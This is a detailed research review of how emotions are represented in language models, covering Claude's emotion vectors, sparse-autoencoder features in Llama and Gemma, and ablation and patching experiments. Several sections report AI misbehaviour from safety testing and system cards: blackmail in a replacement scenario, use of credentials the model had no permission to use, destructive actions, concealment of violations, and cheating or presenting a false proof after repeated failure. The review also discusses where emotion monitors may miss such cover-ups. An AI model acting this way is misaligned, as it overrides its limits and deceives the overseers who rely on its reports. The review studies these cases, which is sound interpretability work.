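Claude's emotion vectors track the emotion most relevant to the current or next few words. They don't persist the way a person's sadness at bad news may last through an unrelated conversation hours later. In a test scenario where Claude plays an email assistant, the "desperate" vector is active when the model reads an executive's plea to keep his affair secret, and again when the assistant learns that it will be replaced in seven minutes. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that when Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends.

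Earlier context still has some effect. In one pair of prompts, a user says a marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announces an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stays somewhat more active throughout the party description in the "really good" version. The difference is large at the start of the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues that each begin by stating which of fifteen emotions one speaker feels, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

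| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The neutral-topic result is probably the most informative, because the speaker's words couldn't reveal the emotion. The researchers took existing dialogues and had a model write only the introductions. In the other four conditions, a model that knew the emotion also wrote the speech and could have left traces of it. The neutral-topic accuracy of 38.6% is still well above chance, but each introduction names the emotion, and the classifier may be detecting information carried over from the introduction.

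The classifier also did poorly on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content and the activations were very weak. The researchers suspect that it learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear classifier misses. The model might also not need one, since a transformer's attention can retrieve information about an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant.

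In their search, Sofroniew and colleagues did find an unexpected kind of vector, which they call an "emotion deflection" vector. They built one for each concealed emotion, using dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion behind another. The deflection vector for anger activates when people say "I am not angry" in circumstances where they might well be. These vectors have little similarity to the story vectors for the same emotions. Adding the deflection vector for fear made a character who had received a death threat insist that he was a man and afraid of nothing.

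When users insulted Claude, the anger-deflection vector was active during its calm replies, but the ordinary anger vector was not. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. This is evidence against interpreting the activity as hidden anger, which the researchers argue should have increased blackmail. They also can't explain why the vectors fire on some strongly positive messages. The main lesson for SAE research is that a feature that fires on "She was not afraid", the denial in the table of test sentences, might track either fear words or denials of fear.

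### Which of these tests exist for SAE features

In their appendices, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the story vectors with the present-speaker and deflection vectors, but they don't appear to compare any of their vectors with SAE features anywhere in the paper. They credit one researcher with early work on "emotion-related dictionary learning features", another name for SAE features, but present no results from it.

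The SAE studies described so far cover only a small part of the same ground.

| Test | Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Individual SAE features for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| The text implies an emotion without naming it | Twelve messages | One controlled example, the "John feels" prompt in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Only a number changes | Tylenol dose and similar templates | None reported |
| Negation | Feeling and not feeling an emotion | None reported |
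| Two people have different emotions | 16 passages | None reported |
| Present speaker and other speaker | Dialogues with randomly assigned emotions | None reported |
| Hidden or lasting emotion | Classifier and deflection vectors | None reported |
| Other languages | None reported | Steering with 24 features in Llama and Gemma, but no test of what makes them fire |

The panic feature in Claude Opus 4.6 is also relevant to unnamed emotion, but Anthropic reported no matched comparison for it. Tigges and colleagues tested negation using a sentiment direction, and Wu and colleagues compared English and Chinese using large groups of features.

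The minimal pairs in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* are texts that differ only in literary technique. Presa and Oliveira kept emotion words out of both versions so that emotion features wouldn't interfere.

The same study offers a way to make pairs for emotion. Presa and Oliveira looked for a feature behind the writing rule "show, don't tell", which means conveying an emotion through actions and physical details without naming it. They compared activations when Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B narrated 60 scenes freely and when they followed the rule. One feature stood out in each model, 32213 in Llama and 15097 in Gemma. When steered with its feature, Gemma described a restaurant breakup through clinking silverware, a hissing steamer and an untouched plate of pasta, with no emotion words. A researcher could use this kind of steering to generate scenes of anger that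 never name it, then run the scenes through the unsteered model. If Llama's anger feature, 26040, still fired, it would be responding to more than vocabulary.

Researchers could also use the SAEs that Google trained on the chat versions of Gemma 3 to test whether features separate the present speaker's emotion from the other speaker's. In Claude, the vectors for the two are nearly at right angles. If Gemma has a similar structure, its SAEs might contain one feature that fires on an angry user's message and another that fires on the reply to it, and a short label such as "anger" could fit both.

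### Steering Llama's descriptions of itself

A chat model's answer when asked how it feels can be a poor guide to its operative emotion, because training strongly affects that answer. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors while Claude completed "He feels" and "I feel". With the "angry" vector added, Claude gave the man clenched fists and bared teeth, but said that it seemed to be "functioning properly" itself and didn't know whether it had feelings.

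Presa and Oliveira used SAE features to try to get past such disclaimers in Llama 3.1 8B. They first compared sentences like "As a language model, I" with first-person sentences about bodily experience, such as feeling the cold. The feature most strongly associated with the first group was 96419, the assistant-voice feature that also produced disgust in their emotion catalogue.

They call it the most "RLHF-loaded" self-feature. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. The label goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't compare the feature before and after this stage. The SAE was trained on the base model's activity, so the feature's direction must already have been useful for reconstructing that activity. Later training may have made the chat model use it more.

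Presa and Oliveira subtracted this feature's direction at ten strengths between 0.5 and 8, with three prompts and three samples each, and Llama's disclaimer that it has no feelings persisted at every strength. At a strength of 12 or more, the model misnamed the company that had made it and then fell into repetitive loops. Suppressing the corresponding feature in Gemma, 70443, gave a similar result. The disclaimer apparently has several sources in the model.

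They then combined the suppression with feature 74037, the reverent voice from their recipe for joy:

x′ = x − 6 d₁/‖d₁‖ + 4.5 d₂/‖d₂‖

Here d₁ is the direction of the assistant-voice feature and d₂ is the direction of the reverent feature. The experiment used five prompts, about introspection, memory, dreams, regret and secrets, with five samples per prompt. The same panel of five language models judged the results on two criteria.

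| Criterion | Samples that passed |
|---|---|
| Substantive first-person experience with no disclaimer before it | 1 of 25 |
| Substantive lyrical or autobiographical content anywhere, even after a disclaimer | 9 of 25 |

The one sample that met the strict criterion begins "I am a consciousness without a body, a mind without a face". With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20% under the strict criterion and from about 18% to 57% under the lenient one.

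Presa and Oliveira conclude that suppressing the assistant voice is a "gate-opener" that lets emotional content from the other feature come through. The size of the intervention alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the two directions are at right angles, the combined vector has a length of 7.5, and the denial had persisted under a larger intervention, subtracting 8 along the assistant-voice direction. But a single success is weak evidence that the features interact.

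The nine lenient passes are even harder to attribute to the combination, because amplifying the reverent feature alone also made Llama deny that it was alive and then describe itself lyrically, which the lenient criterion allows. The researchers give sample text for this control but no pass rate. They would also need to replace the reverent feature with a random one of the same strength, to see whether the suppressed disclaimer sometimes disappears anyway.

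Neither outcome shows whether the model has feelings. The persistent denial shows that Llama has a robust habit of denying them. Llama's makers could have trained that habit into a model with or without feelings, so the habit's robustness is little evidence of whether the denial is true.

The lyrical text is no better as evidence. Presa and Oliveira steered the model away from the voice that issues disclaimers and towards a reverent, grateful one, and the output changed accordingly. A model trained on poems, memoirs and stories about conscious machines can write such lines whether or not it feels anything. The idea of a gate also implies that the emotional content was already there, but steering may have created it.

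The result isn't clear evidence of an operative emotion either. The successful sample mentions a mind, a soul and a "boundless expanse of thought", but it doesn't express any particular emotion. A useful control would be to apply the same steering while Llama speaks as a lighthouse or a kettle. If Llama still claimed to be a consciousness without a body in that role, the features would control a style of first-person writing rather than the model's reports about itself.

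## Emotion or the situation that usually causes it

Frustration usually follows repeated failure, and desperation usually comes with running out of options. A feature that fires on texts about these emotions might therefore represent the emotion or the situation that usually causes it. For example, the panic feature in Claude Opus 4.6 also fires on long chains of thought that express no distress. Emotion vectors have the same ambiguity, because researchers build them from stories in which something causes the emotion.

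### Crossing the emotion with its cause

To separate an emotion from the situation that usually causes it, researchers need texts in which the same emotion has different causes, and texts in which the same situation leads to different emotions. Boredom and waiting are a convenient pair because people often have one without the other. The four sentences below are invented.

| | Waiting | Not waiting |
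|---|---|---|
| **Bored** | "The train was forty minutes late, and Omar had read every poster twice." | "By the ninth slide on pension law, Omar was counting ceiling tiles." |
| **Not bored** | "The surgeon was still in there, and Omar couldn't take his eyes off the door." | "Omar laughed so hard at the puppets that he dropped his ice cream." |

Suppose a feature fires at 5.0 on the late train, 0.4 on the lecture, 4.6 on the surgeon and 0 on the puppets. Averaging over rows and columns gives

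effect of waiting = (5.0 + 4.6)/2 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 4.6

effect of boredom = (5.0 + 0.4)/2 − (4.6 + 0)/2 = 0.4

This feature represents waiting. A researcher who compared only the train example (activation 5.0) with the puppet example (activation 0) might well call it a boredom feature.

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the same 100 topics for every emotion, with twelve stories per topic, so a vector is unlikely to reflect a particular setting.

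Using the same topics for different emotions doesn't remove each emotion's typical cause. Whatever the topic, a desperate character is nearly always desperate because few options remain. For such emotions, the most useful texts describe the situation without the emotion, such as a story about a chess player who sees that every move loses but cheerfully plays on.

### Scenic features in Llama

The clearest known cases of features that represent a scene are in Llama 3.1 8B. Presa and Oliveira ran the model on 60 short scenes, five for each of twelve emotions, and looked for the features whose activation on one emotion's scenes stood out most. For three emotions, the top feature promoted words for a setting. Presa and Oliveira call these features "scenic".

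| Emotion of the scenes | Most distinctive feature | Words it promotes | Feature chosen later for its emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 83877 | "wait", "waiting", "patience" | 39496 |
| Excitement | 37551 | "festival", "concert", "music", "camping" | 18432 |
| Confusion | 57497 | "street", "city", "sidewalk" | 88159 |

Presa and Oliveira steered Llama with feature 57497 at strengths from 8 to 24, using three kinds of prompt. Llama wrote about people lost in cities, but the judges found confusion in 0 of 7 samples. The researchers at first concluded that training on human feedback had blocked Llama from expressing confusion. They then searched the whole SAE for features that promote words such as "misconception" and "confusion". Two features from that search, 88159 and 73492, each produced confusion in 3 of 3 samples.

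If features 57497 and 88159 were equally likely to produce confusion, the chance that all three successes in the ten samples came from 88159 would be 1 in 120. The judges tend to label incoherent text as confusion, which weakens the evidence from the three successes but can't explain the seven failures, because it would have made that label more common in those samples too.

It is less clear why a feature for streets fired so distinctively on confusion. Llama may have learned that people get lost in cities, or several of the five confusion scenes may have been set in cities. With only five scenes per emotion, a setting that a few of them happen to share can determine which feature ranks first.

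The words a feature promotes aren't enough to tell whether it represents an emotion or the situation that usually causes it, because a true boredom feature might promote "waiting" as a likely next topic. Successful steering isn't enough either, as with Llama's atmospheric feature for awe. A model that starts to describe a cathedral at dawn will probably go on to write about awe anyway, so a feature for the setting can pass a steering test for the emotion.

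### Two hypotheses about Claude's emotion vectors

A street is a concrete setting, but a model might also represent situations abstractly, for example as having no acceptable way to finish a task. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris, an astrophysicist at the University of Cambridge, asks whether Claude's emotion vectors represent abstract situations of this kind. She wrote the note in response to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and describes two hypotheses that each fit most of the published results.

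The model has functional emotions, which are representations that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. When the model runs out of options, the "desperate" vector becomes active, which makes it more likely to take extreme measures.

The model represents the structure of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is to be monitored, how many actions are still available and whether the consequences are reversible. It then produces what usually follows in such a situation. Emotion vectors overlap with these representations because people describe situations in emotional language, but the emotional part of the vectors doesn't cause the behaviour.

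On the second hypothesis, steering with an emotion vector still works, because the vector also pushes the model along the situational direction. The difference matters for monitoring. If the "desperate" vector lies close to the direction for tight constraints and at right angles to the one for being watched, its reading rises as constraints tighten but doesn't change when the model detects that it is being watched. Someone who monitored only emotion vectors would miss the second situation.

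### What the Mythos Preview system card reports

Anthropic used both SAE features and emotion vectors to study misbehaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview. The SAE covers one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The emotion vectors come from the method used for Sonnet 4.5. A third tool, the activation verbaliser, is a new name for the activation oracle from the work on Opus 4.6.

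The two main tools seldom cover the same episodes.

| Kind of episode | SAE features that were active | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive or overeager actions | Unsafe and risky code, policy violation, evasion, persisting after failure | Positive ones higher and negative ones lower just before the action |
| Covering up a violation (two episodes) | Strategic manipulation, concealment, avoiding suspicion, rationalising theft | None reported |
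| Repeated failure at a task | None reported | "Desperate" and "frustrated" rise |
| Answer thrashing | None reported | "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rise |

Peiris complains about this gap. The cover-ups, arguably the most worrying episodes, have no emotion-vector readings, and the task failures, where the "desperate" vector rises before the model cheats, have no SAE readings.

Most of the SAE labels in the table name a situation or an act, though some could easily have named an emotion instead. The "persisting after failure" feature fired each time an attempt failed, much like the feature that Anthropic called "frustration" in Opus 4.6. Another feature, which responds to phrases like "jackpot", activated more strongly as the model made progress. Anthropic relates it to discovering a reward, but "excitement" would describe it about as well.

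One SAE feature in the system card has an emotion label, "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It fired when the model considered emptying files because a fault in a training task had left it without a tool for deleting them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, which is more a judgement about the act than a feeling about it. The company reports no steering or ablation of this feature, so the feature's role in the decision is unknown.

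To find out which representations affect destructive actions, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the action and had the model continue with various vectors added. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic found this result somewhat unexpected, and suggests that negative emotion leads to rumination, which gives the model time to notice a risk. Anthropic calls the representations of frustration and paranoia "features" in the text, but the accompanying chart presents the negative emotions as emotion vectors, so these probably aren't SAE results.

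Anthropic used an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" to steer a model in an episode where it had searched for credentials it had no permission to use. Subtracting the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strongly adding it also reduced the searching, but because the model refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the misbehaviour, while larger amounts led mainly to refusals. Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both a kind of act and a negative attitude towards it.

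In support, the ten emotion vectors closest to this feature are all unpleasant and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But their cosine similarity with the feature is only 0.13. The overlap is probably real, since the similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely exceeds 0.05, but each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

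**Repeated failure.** In one episode from its emotion-vector research, Anthropic asked the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that the special case would work. At the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

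In another episode, a tool returned no output in 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. The fault in the tool stayed the same throughout, so it can't alone explain these changes. But the model was running out of workarounds to try, so the changes could still reflect its situation. The model also wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate", so its vocabulary may account for part of the signal.

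Anthropic averaged results over 40 examples of answer thrashing. The negative vectors rose at the first wrong answer and returned to normal when the model recovered, while "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. This timing is consistent with the vectors representing either an emotion or the situation that usually causes it. "Stubborn" and "obstinate" are especially weak evidence of an emotion, because they describe someone who keeps doing the same thing, which is what happens in answer thrashing.

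### Peiris's argument and her test

Peiris thinks the situational hypothesis explains the following results with one mechanism, while the functional-emotion hypothesis needs a separate explanation for each. Negative emotions seem to protect against destructive actions, but desperation precedes cheating. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a trait, yet both make the model more careful. The "satisfied" vector rises on an incorrect proof.

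None of these is a serious difficulty for functional emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear makes people retreat and anger makes them attack. A worried person and a methodical person both check the door twice. People are also often satisfied with wrong proofs, because satisfaction depends on whether they think they have succeeded. Peiris fairly objects that the hypothesis is hard to falsify if each emotion can have its own effect. But the claim that a model does whatever fits its situation is also hard to falsify, unless someone specifies in advance what each situation leads to.

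She describes the Sonnet 4.5 steering results inconsistently. She first reports, correctly, that adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating without visible desperation in the text. Later she says the reverse, that desperation steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour.

The proposed test applies both tools to the same episodes. The table gives the predictions, though Peiris states some of them for only one side.

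| Measurement | If functional emotions drive the behaviour | If situational contexts drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors during the cover-ups | Clear activity that varies with the SAE features | Flat or neutral while the concealment features are strongly active |
| Emotion vectors within one cover-up, from the violation to the hiding of it | Activity persists through both phases | Activity in the first phase only |
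| SAE features for cheating during task failures | Active only after "desperate" rises | Active before "desperate" or at the same time |

The second row is possible because the activation verbaliser described one violation in terms of growing excitement, then described its concealment as purely strategic. Peiris also suggests comparing the directions of the concealment features with the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for "unsafe and risky code". This comparison would not require running the model again.

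The test would show whether monitoring emotion vectors misses cover-ups, but it is weaker as a test of what the vectors represent. If the vectors stay flat during a cover-up, that might only mean that this behaviour isn't emotional, and "desperate" could still represent desperation elsewhere. Timing is ambiguous as well. People usually recognise a situation before they react to it emotionally, so a feature for being out of options should activate first whether "desperate" represents the emotion or the situation that usually causes it.

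The cheerful chess player would be a better test of whether the "desperate" feature represents tight constraints or desperation. The feature should be about as active for this player as for a distraught one if it represents tight constraints, and much less active if it represents desperation.

There seems to be no published reply to Peiris as of October 2026, and no joint analysis of these episodes. Anthropic did combine the two tools to study the model's answers to questions about its own circumstances. SAE features for "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" fired on some responses with strong negative emotion readings, but the researchers thought these features might only reflect the text, which mentioned performing contentment. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

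### The case for an emotion and the case for a situation

The best evidence that a vector represents an emotion rather than the situation that usually causes it is the range of text that activates it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors activate on open expressions of an emotion, references to someone who has it, and situations likely to provoke it. A vector that represented only the situation should not activate on a description of a shaking voice when the text gives no cause for it.

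The vectors also promote different words from Llama's scenic features. The "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "angry" vector promotes "rage" and "fury", although the stories used to build the vectors avoided the emotion's name and direct synonyms. The "desperate" vector promotes a more mixed set of words, with "bankrupt" alongside "desperate" and "urgent".

Steering with emotion vectors can also change how Claude evaluates an activity, even when the activity's description stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This result fits the view that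 the vectors represent emotions better than the view that they represent types of situations, though a vector for general positivity might have the same effect.

The best evidence that emotion vectors represent situations rather than the emotions themselves comes from a similar experiment in the Mythos Preview system card, this time without steering. Anthropic had four Claude models choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600, and compared the choices with emotion vectors measured just before the model began its reply. Preference correlated with high arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). In Opus 4.6, the "enraged" vector correlated with preference at 0.44.

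The anger vector probably responds to something in the task, such as an injustice or high stakes, since it would be odd if the model preferred tasks that made it angry. Anthropic itself points to challenging problems and difficult circumstances. In the same analysis, an SAE feature for intellectual tasks with many parts was closest in direction to the emotion vectors for "stimulated" and "inspired". The feature is labelled for a kind of task, but it partly overlaps with vectors labelled for emotions.

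*When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a third interpretation, that some of these vectors serve functions with no human equivalent. "Desperate", for example, might help the model manage conflicting constraints on what it may write. In the post's example, xAI's model Grok 4 became insulting in a chat under restrictive instructions and calmer under more compatible ones. But the second set of instructions also included a statement that the user expected composure, which could explain the change, so the example is weak evidence. This interpretation is close to Peiris's situational hypothesis, since both link the "desperate" vector to having few acceptable options left.

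The two hypotheses may also be less opposed than they look. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that an emotion is partly an evaluation of one's situation, such as whether it threatens something one cares about and whether one can do anything about it. On this view, having few ways out is part of desperation, just as loss is part of grief. Several of Peiris's situational dimensions, including tight constraints and irreversible consequences, resemble these evaluations, so finding them in the "desperate" vector would not count against its label. This defence doesn't work for Llama's scenic features, because streets and festivals aren't part of what confusion and excitement are.

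*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that appraisal produces human emotions, but argues that a functional emotion must also reorganise processing, for example by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions, and not only detect emotional situations. The paper finds that Claude's representations don't reorganise processing in this way. However, steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it skip deliberation and act sooner, which is some evidence against that conclusion.

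If an emotion concept includes its usual cause, "desperate" should be somewhat active for a cheerful chess player in a lost position and more active for a distraught player in the same position. Suppose its activation is 0 for a cheerful player who is winning, 2 for the cheerful player in the lost position, and 5 for the distraught one. The situation alone would then account for 2 of the 5 points, and the player's distress for the other 3.

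## What happens when emotion features are removed or transplanted

Ablation and activation patching can show whether an emotion feature affects the model's answers or merely fires on certain texts. Anthropic's researchers tried removing a sadness feature from Claude 3 Sonnet on one short sentence. Shu and colleagues ran such tests on thousands of texts in seven open models. Theirs is probably the largest causal study of emotion features so far.

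Their models are Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 3 the researchers used two sets of SAEs with different sparsity, which makes eleven combinations of model and SAE. The 9,870 texts with self-reported emotions come from four datasets, and the study covers anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. The model reads each text inside a fixed prompt:

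In this text: [text], the emotion implied is:

The researchers then compare the logits of the six emotion names and count the name with the highest logit as the model's answer. The answer can't be "terror" or "frustration", even if those words have higher logits. Because the writers describe their own feelings, the researchers can't use the texts to separate described emotion from the speaker's own.

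### How the study selects emotion features

The first step, described earlier, keeps the features with the highest average activation on each emotion's texts. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, a colon, just before the model answers. This step alone keeps many irrelevant features. For example, a feature that fires on every colon would rank high for all six emotions.

In the second step, Shu and colleagues ablate each candidate feature and record the change, w, in the logit of each emotion's name. They follow the method of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced a model's behaviour to small sets of SAE features and edited a classifier by removing features that people judged irrelevant to its task.

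The third step measures how concentrated that effect is on one emotion. The researchers convert the changes into shares and compute the normalised entropy, H:

pₑ = |wₑ| / Σ|wₑ′|

H = −(1/ln 6) Σ pₑ ln pₑ

H is 0 if the whole effect falls on one emotion and 1 if it falls equally on all six. The table shows two invented features, each with changes that add up to 1, so each change is also its share of the total.

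| | Anger | Joy | Sadness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Feature B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

For feature A, the sum is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.64, and dividing by −ln 6 gives 0.36. Feature A mostly affects "fear". Feature B might represent that the prompt asks for an emotion.

To separate the two kinds, the researchers fit two overlapping bell curves to the entropy values and keep the features that belong to the lower one. This method produces two groups even if the values spread smoothly from low to high, so the boundary may be somewhat arbitrary. The formula also doesn't account for the size of a feature's effects, so a feature whose effects were each a hundredth of feature A's would have the same entropy.

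In the last step, the researchers rank the remaining features by their effect and remove the top one, then the top two together, and so on up to 30. They select the smallest set beyond which the effect stops growing. This leaves an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. Fear has the fewest features, with the strongest average effect, and surprise comes next. Disgust has more features with weaker effects.

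### Removing the features

Shu and colleagues remove all the selected features for one emotion at one layer and count how many of the originally correct answers change. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the earliest emotion features changes fewer than 20% of these answers, while removing those in the final layers can change about 80%. Later layers can probably compensate for an early removal by drawing on the text again, but few layers remain to do this near the end of the network.

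At each model's most sensitive layer, fear answers change most often, followed by joy. Disgust answers change least often, followed by surprise. Answers generally change less often in the chat versions of Gemma 3 than in the other models, especially for sadness and fear.

Shu and colleagues suggest that disgust resists ablation because it is spread across many weak features. This explanation is plausible for disgust but doesn't fit surprise, which by their own measure has one of the most concentrated sets of features. If a few strong features carried surprise, removing them should easily change the answer.

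The size of the lead may explain this. Removing one layer's selected features lowers the "surprise" logit by 1.38 on average across the models, close to the 1.45 for fear. But, as with "John feels", a loss changes the answer only if it is larger than the answer's lead. The models do worst on surprise, so the few surprise texts they get right may be unusually clear. Removing surprise features may also lower the logit of a rival such as "joy", which would protect the lead. Measuring the average lead for each emotion before and after ablation would help decide between these explanations.

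### Transplanting them into another text

In the patching test, the researchers transplant the activations of an emotion's features into a text about another emotion. For example, they move the activations of the fear features from a text about fear and count how often the model's answer becomes "fear". The success rate again rises towards the later layers. Fear is the easiest emotion to transplant and disgust is the hardest.

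Transplanting is a harder test than removal because the answer has to change to one particular emotion, not just to any of the other five, and because the receiving text's own features stay active. Suppose that "joy" leads both "fear" and "disgust" by 1.2 logits on a text, and that a transplant adds as much as an ablation typically removes. Transplanting fear adds 1.45 logits, which is enough to change the answer, but transplanting disgust adds only 0.91. A low success rate for disgust can therefore mean that the disgust features are weak or that the text's own emotion is strong.

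A successful transplant doesn't show that the copied features would make the model write a frightened story or comfort a frightened user.

### Restoring the next layer's features

Shu and colleagues also asked how the features at different layers are connected. They remove an emotion's features at one layer (X), then set its features at the next selected layer (M) back to the values they had in the normal run. With s for the logit of the emotion's name, the share of the loss that this restores is

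R = [s(X removed, M restored) − s(X removed)] / [s(normal) − s(X removed)]

If removing X lowers the "fear" logit from 12.0 to 10.5, and restoring M brings it back up to 11.8, R is 1.3/1.5, or 87%.

| Emotion | Logit lost when the earlier set is removed | Logit lost when the later set is removed | Average recovery | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.45 | 1.73 | 91% | 73–105% |
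| Joy | 1.29 | 1.54 | 80% | 73–91% |
| Anger | 0.93 | 1.11 | 80% | 68–91% |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 1.57 | 77% | 59–87% |
| Sadness | 1.09 | 1.36 | 76% | 59–88% |
| Disgust | 0.91 | 1.08 | 65% | 51–75% |

A recovery above 100% means that, apart from their effect on the later set, the earlier features slightly lower the logit. (The paper's text gives narrower ranges for fear and disgust than its table does.)

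Shu and colleagues interpret the high recoveries as a pathway in which features at one layer pass emotional information to features at the next. Part of the result may instead come from SAEs at different layers detecting the same vector. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so this would happen if the SAEs at layers 20 and 21 both had a fear feature with nearly the same direction. Removing the vector at layer 20 would also remove it at layer 21, and restoring the second feature would put it back. Comparing the decoder directions of the two layers' features would show how often this happens.

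An example from an earlier version of the paper is better evidence that the features build on one another. In a text about an aeroplane that hits turbulence and suddenly drops, a layer 16 feature in Gemma 2 2B for stunts and action sequences affects a layer 17 feature for evacuations and emergencies, which in turn affects a layer 18 feature for fear. Further fear features follow, and one in the final layer has the largest effect on the "fear" logit. The model seems to represent the type of situation before the emotion. This is only one text, and the feature descriptions were generated automatically, but the example shows how the restoration test could distinguish a change of content from a repeated vector.

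### Rescaling the features

If disgust features are too weak, strengthening them should help the model recognise disgust. Shu and colleagues first multiplied some hand-picked disgust features by factors from 1.2 to 16. The F1 score for disgust rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, levelling off at a factor of about 8, while the scores for most other emotions hardly changed. (F1 combines the share of "disgust" answers that are right with the share of disgust texts the model identifies.) Strengthening surprise features in the same way made recognition worse for nearly every emotion.

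The researchers then learned a separate multiplier for each selected feature, training on 80% of the texts and testing on the rest. They rescaled features in seven of the eleven combinations of model and SAE, using an average of about 168 multipliers for each. The paper's average of 251 per model covers all eleven combinations.

Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the six emotions, rose in all seven models. The table gives averages and, for comparison, includes few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples in the prompt. The researchers didn't use the EmoEvent or XED datasets for training.

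| Measure | Unchanged model | Few-shot prompting | Rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, main dataset | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| F1 for disgust | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| F1 for surprise | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1, EmoEvent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1, XED | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Rescaling barely affected performance elsewhere, with the average score on four general benchmarks at 0.74 both before and after. The comparison with few-shot prompting is uneven because the multipliers were fitted to thousands of labelled texts. Emotion vectors scored about 0.48 on EmoEvent, slightly better than the rescaled features.

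The gains also depend on the wording of the prompt. Shu and colleagues tried three other prompts with the same meaning and averaged the results. In the base version of Gemma 3 12B, rescaling raised macro-F1 from 0.65 to 0.71 with the original prompt, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 with the other three. In the chat version, it lowered the score on the other prompts from 0.64 to 0.61, with losses for anger, joy and sadness. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its gain, rising from 0.62 to 0.67. The multipliers for the larger Gemma models therefore seem to correct answers to one particular prompt more than they improve emotion recognition in general.

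Some of the gain may come from simply changing how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the model assigns "anger" a logit of 3.0 and "disgust" 2.6 on a text about spoiled food, and 3.4 and 1.5 on a text about a theft. Adding 0.6 to the "disgust" logit on every text would correct the first answer and keep the second, without changing how the model represents either emotion. Fitting six such constants on the same training texts would show how much of the gain is possible without the features.

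In the earlier version of the study, linear classifiers trained on the SAE features from late layers identified the emotion more than 90% of the time. If that figure is reliable, most of the information about disgust is already in the features, and the model fails to turn it into the right answer. That would count against the paper's claim that models struggle with disgust because they represent it weakly. The figure is uncertain, though, because it is well above what rescaling achieved and the test texts may have been easier.

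### An emotion, or the word for it

Every test so far measures the logit of an emotion's name at the token just before the model would write it. A feature that did nothing but make "fear" the next word would pass all of these tests. It would fire at the colon after frightening texts, its effect would be concentrated on fear, and transplanting it would change the answer to "fear". Models can have features of this kind, such as the "say 48" feature in Claude Opus 4.6.

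In the final layer, this is the only way for a feature to pass. No further layers remain that could use the feature for anything else, so if we ignore the final rescaling, removing it changes the logit by

Δ = −z (u · d)

where z is its activation, d its decoder direction, and u the row of the unembedding matrix for "fear". The effect is just the feature's logit-lens score for the word, multiplied by its activation. A few layers earlier, a feature can also act through the layers that remain, but it has less and less opportunity to do so. The 80% rate in Gemma 2 9B comes from the final layers, so the most dramatic result in the study says the least about emotion.

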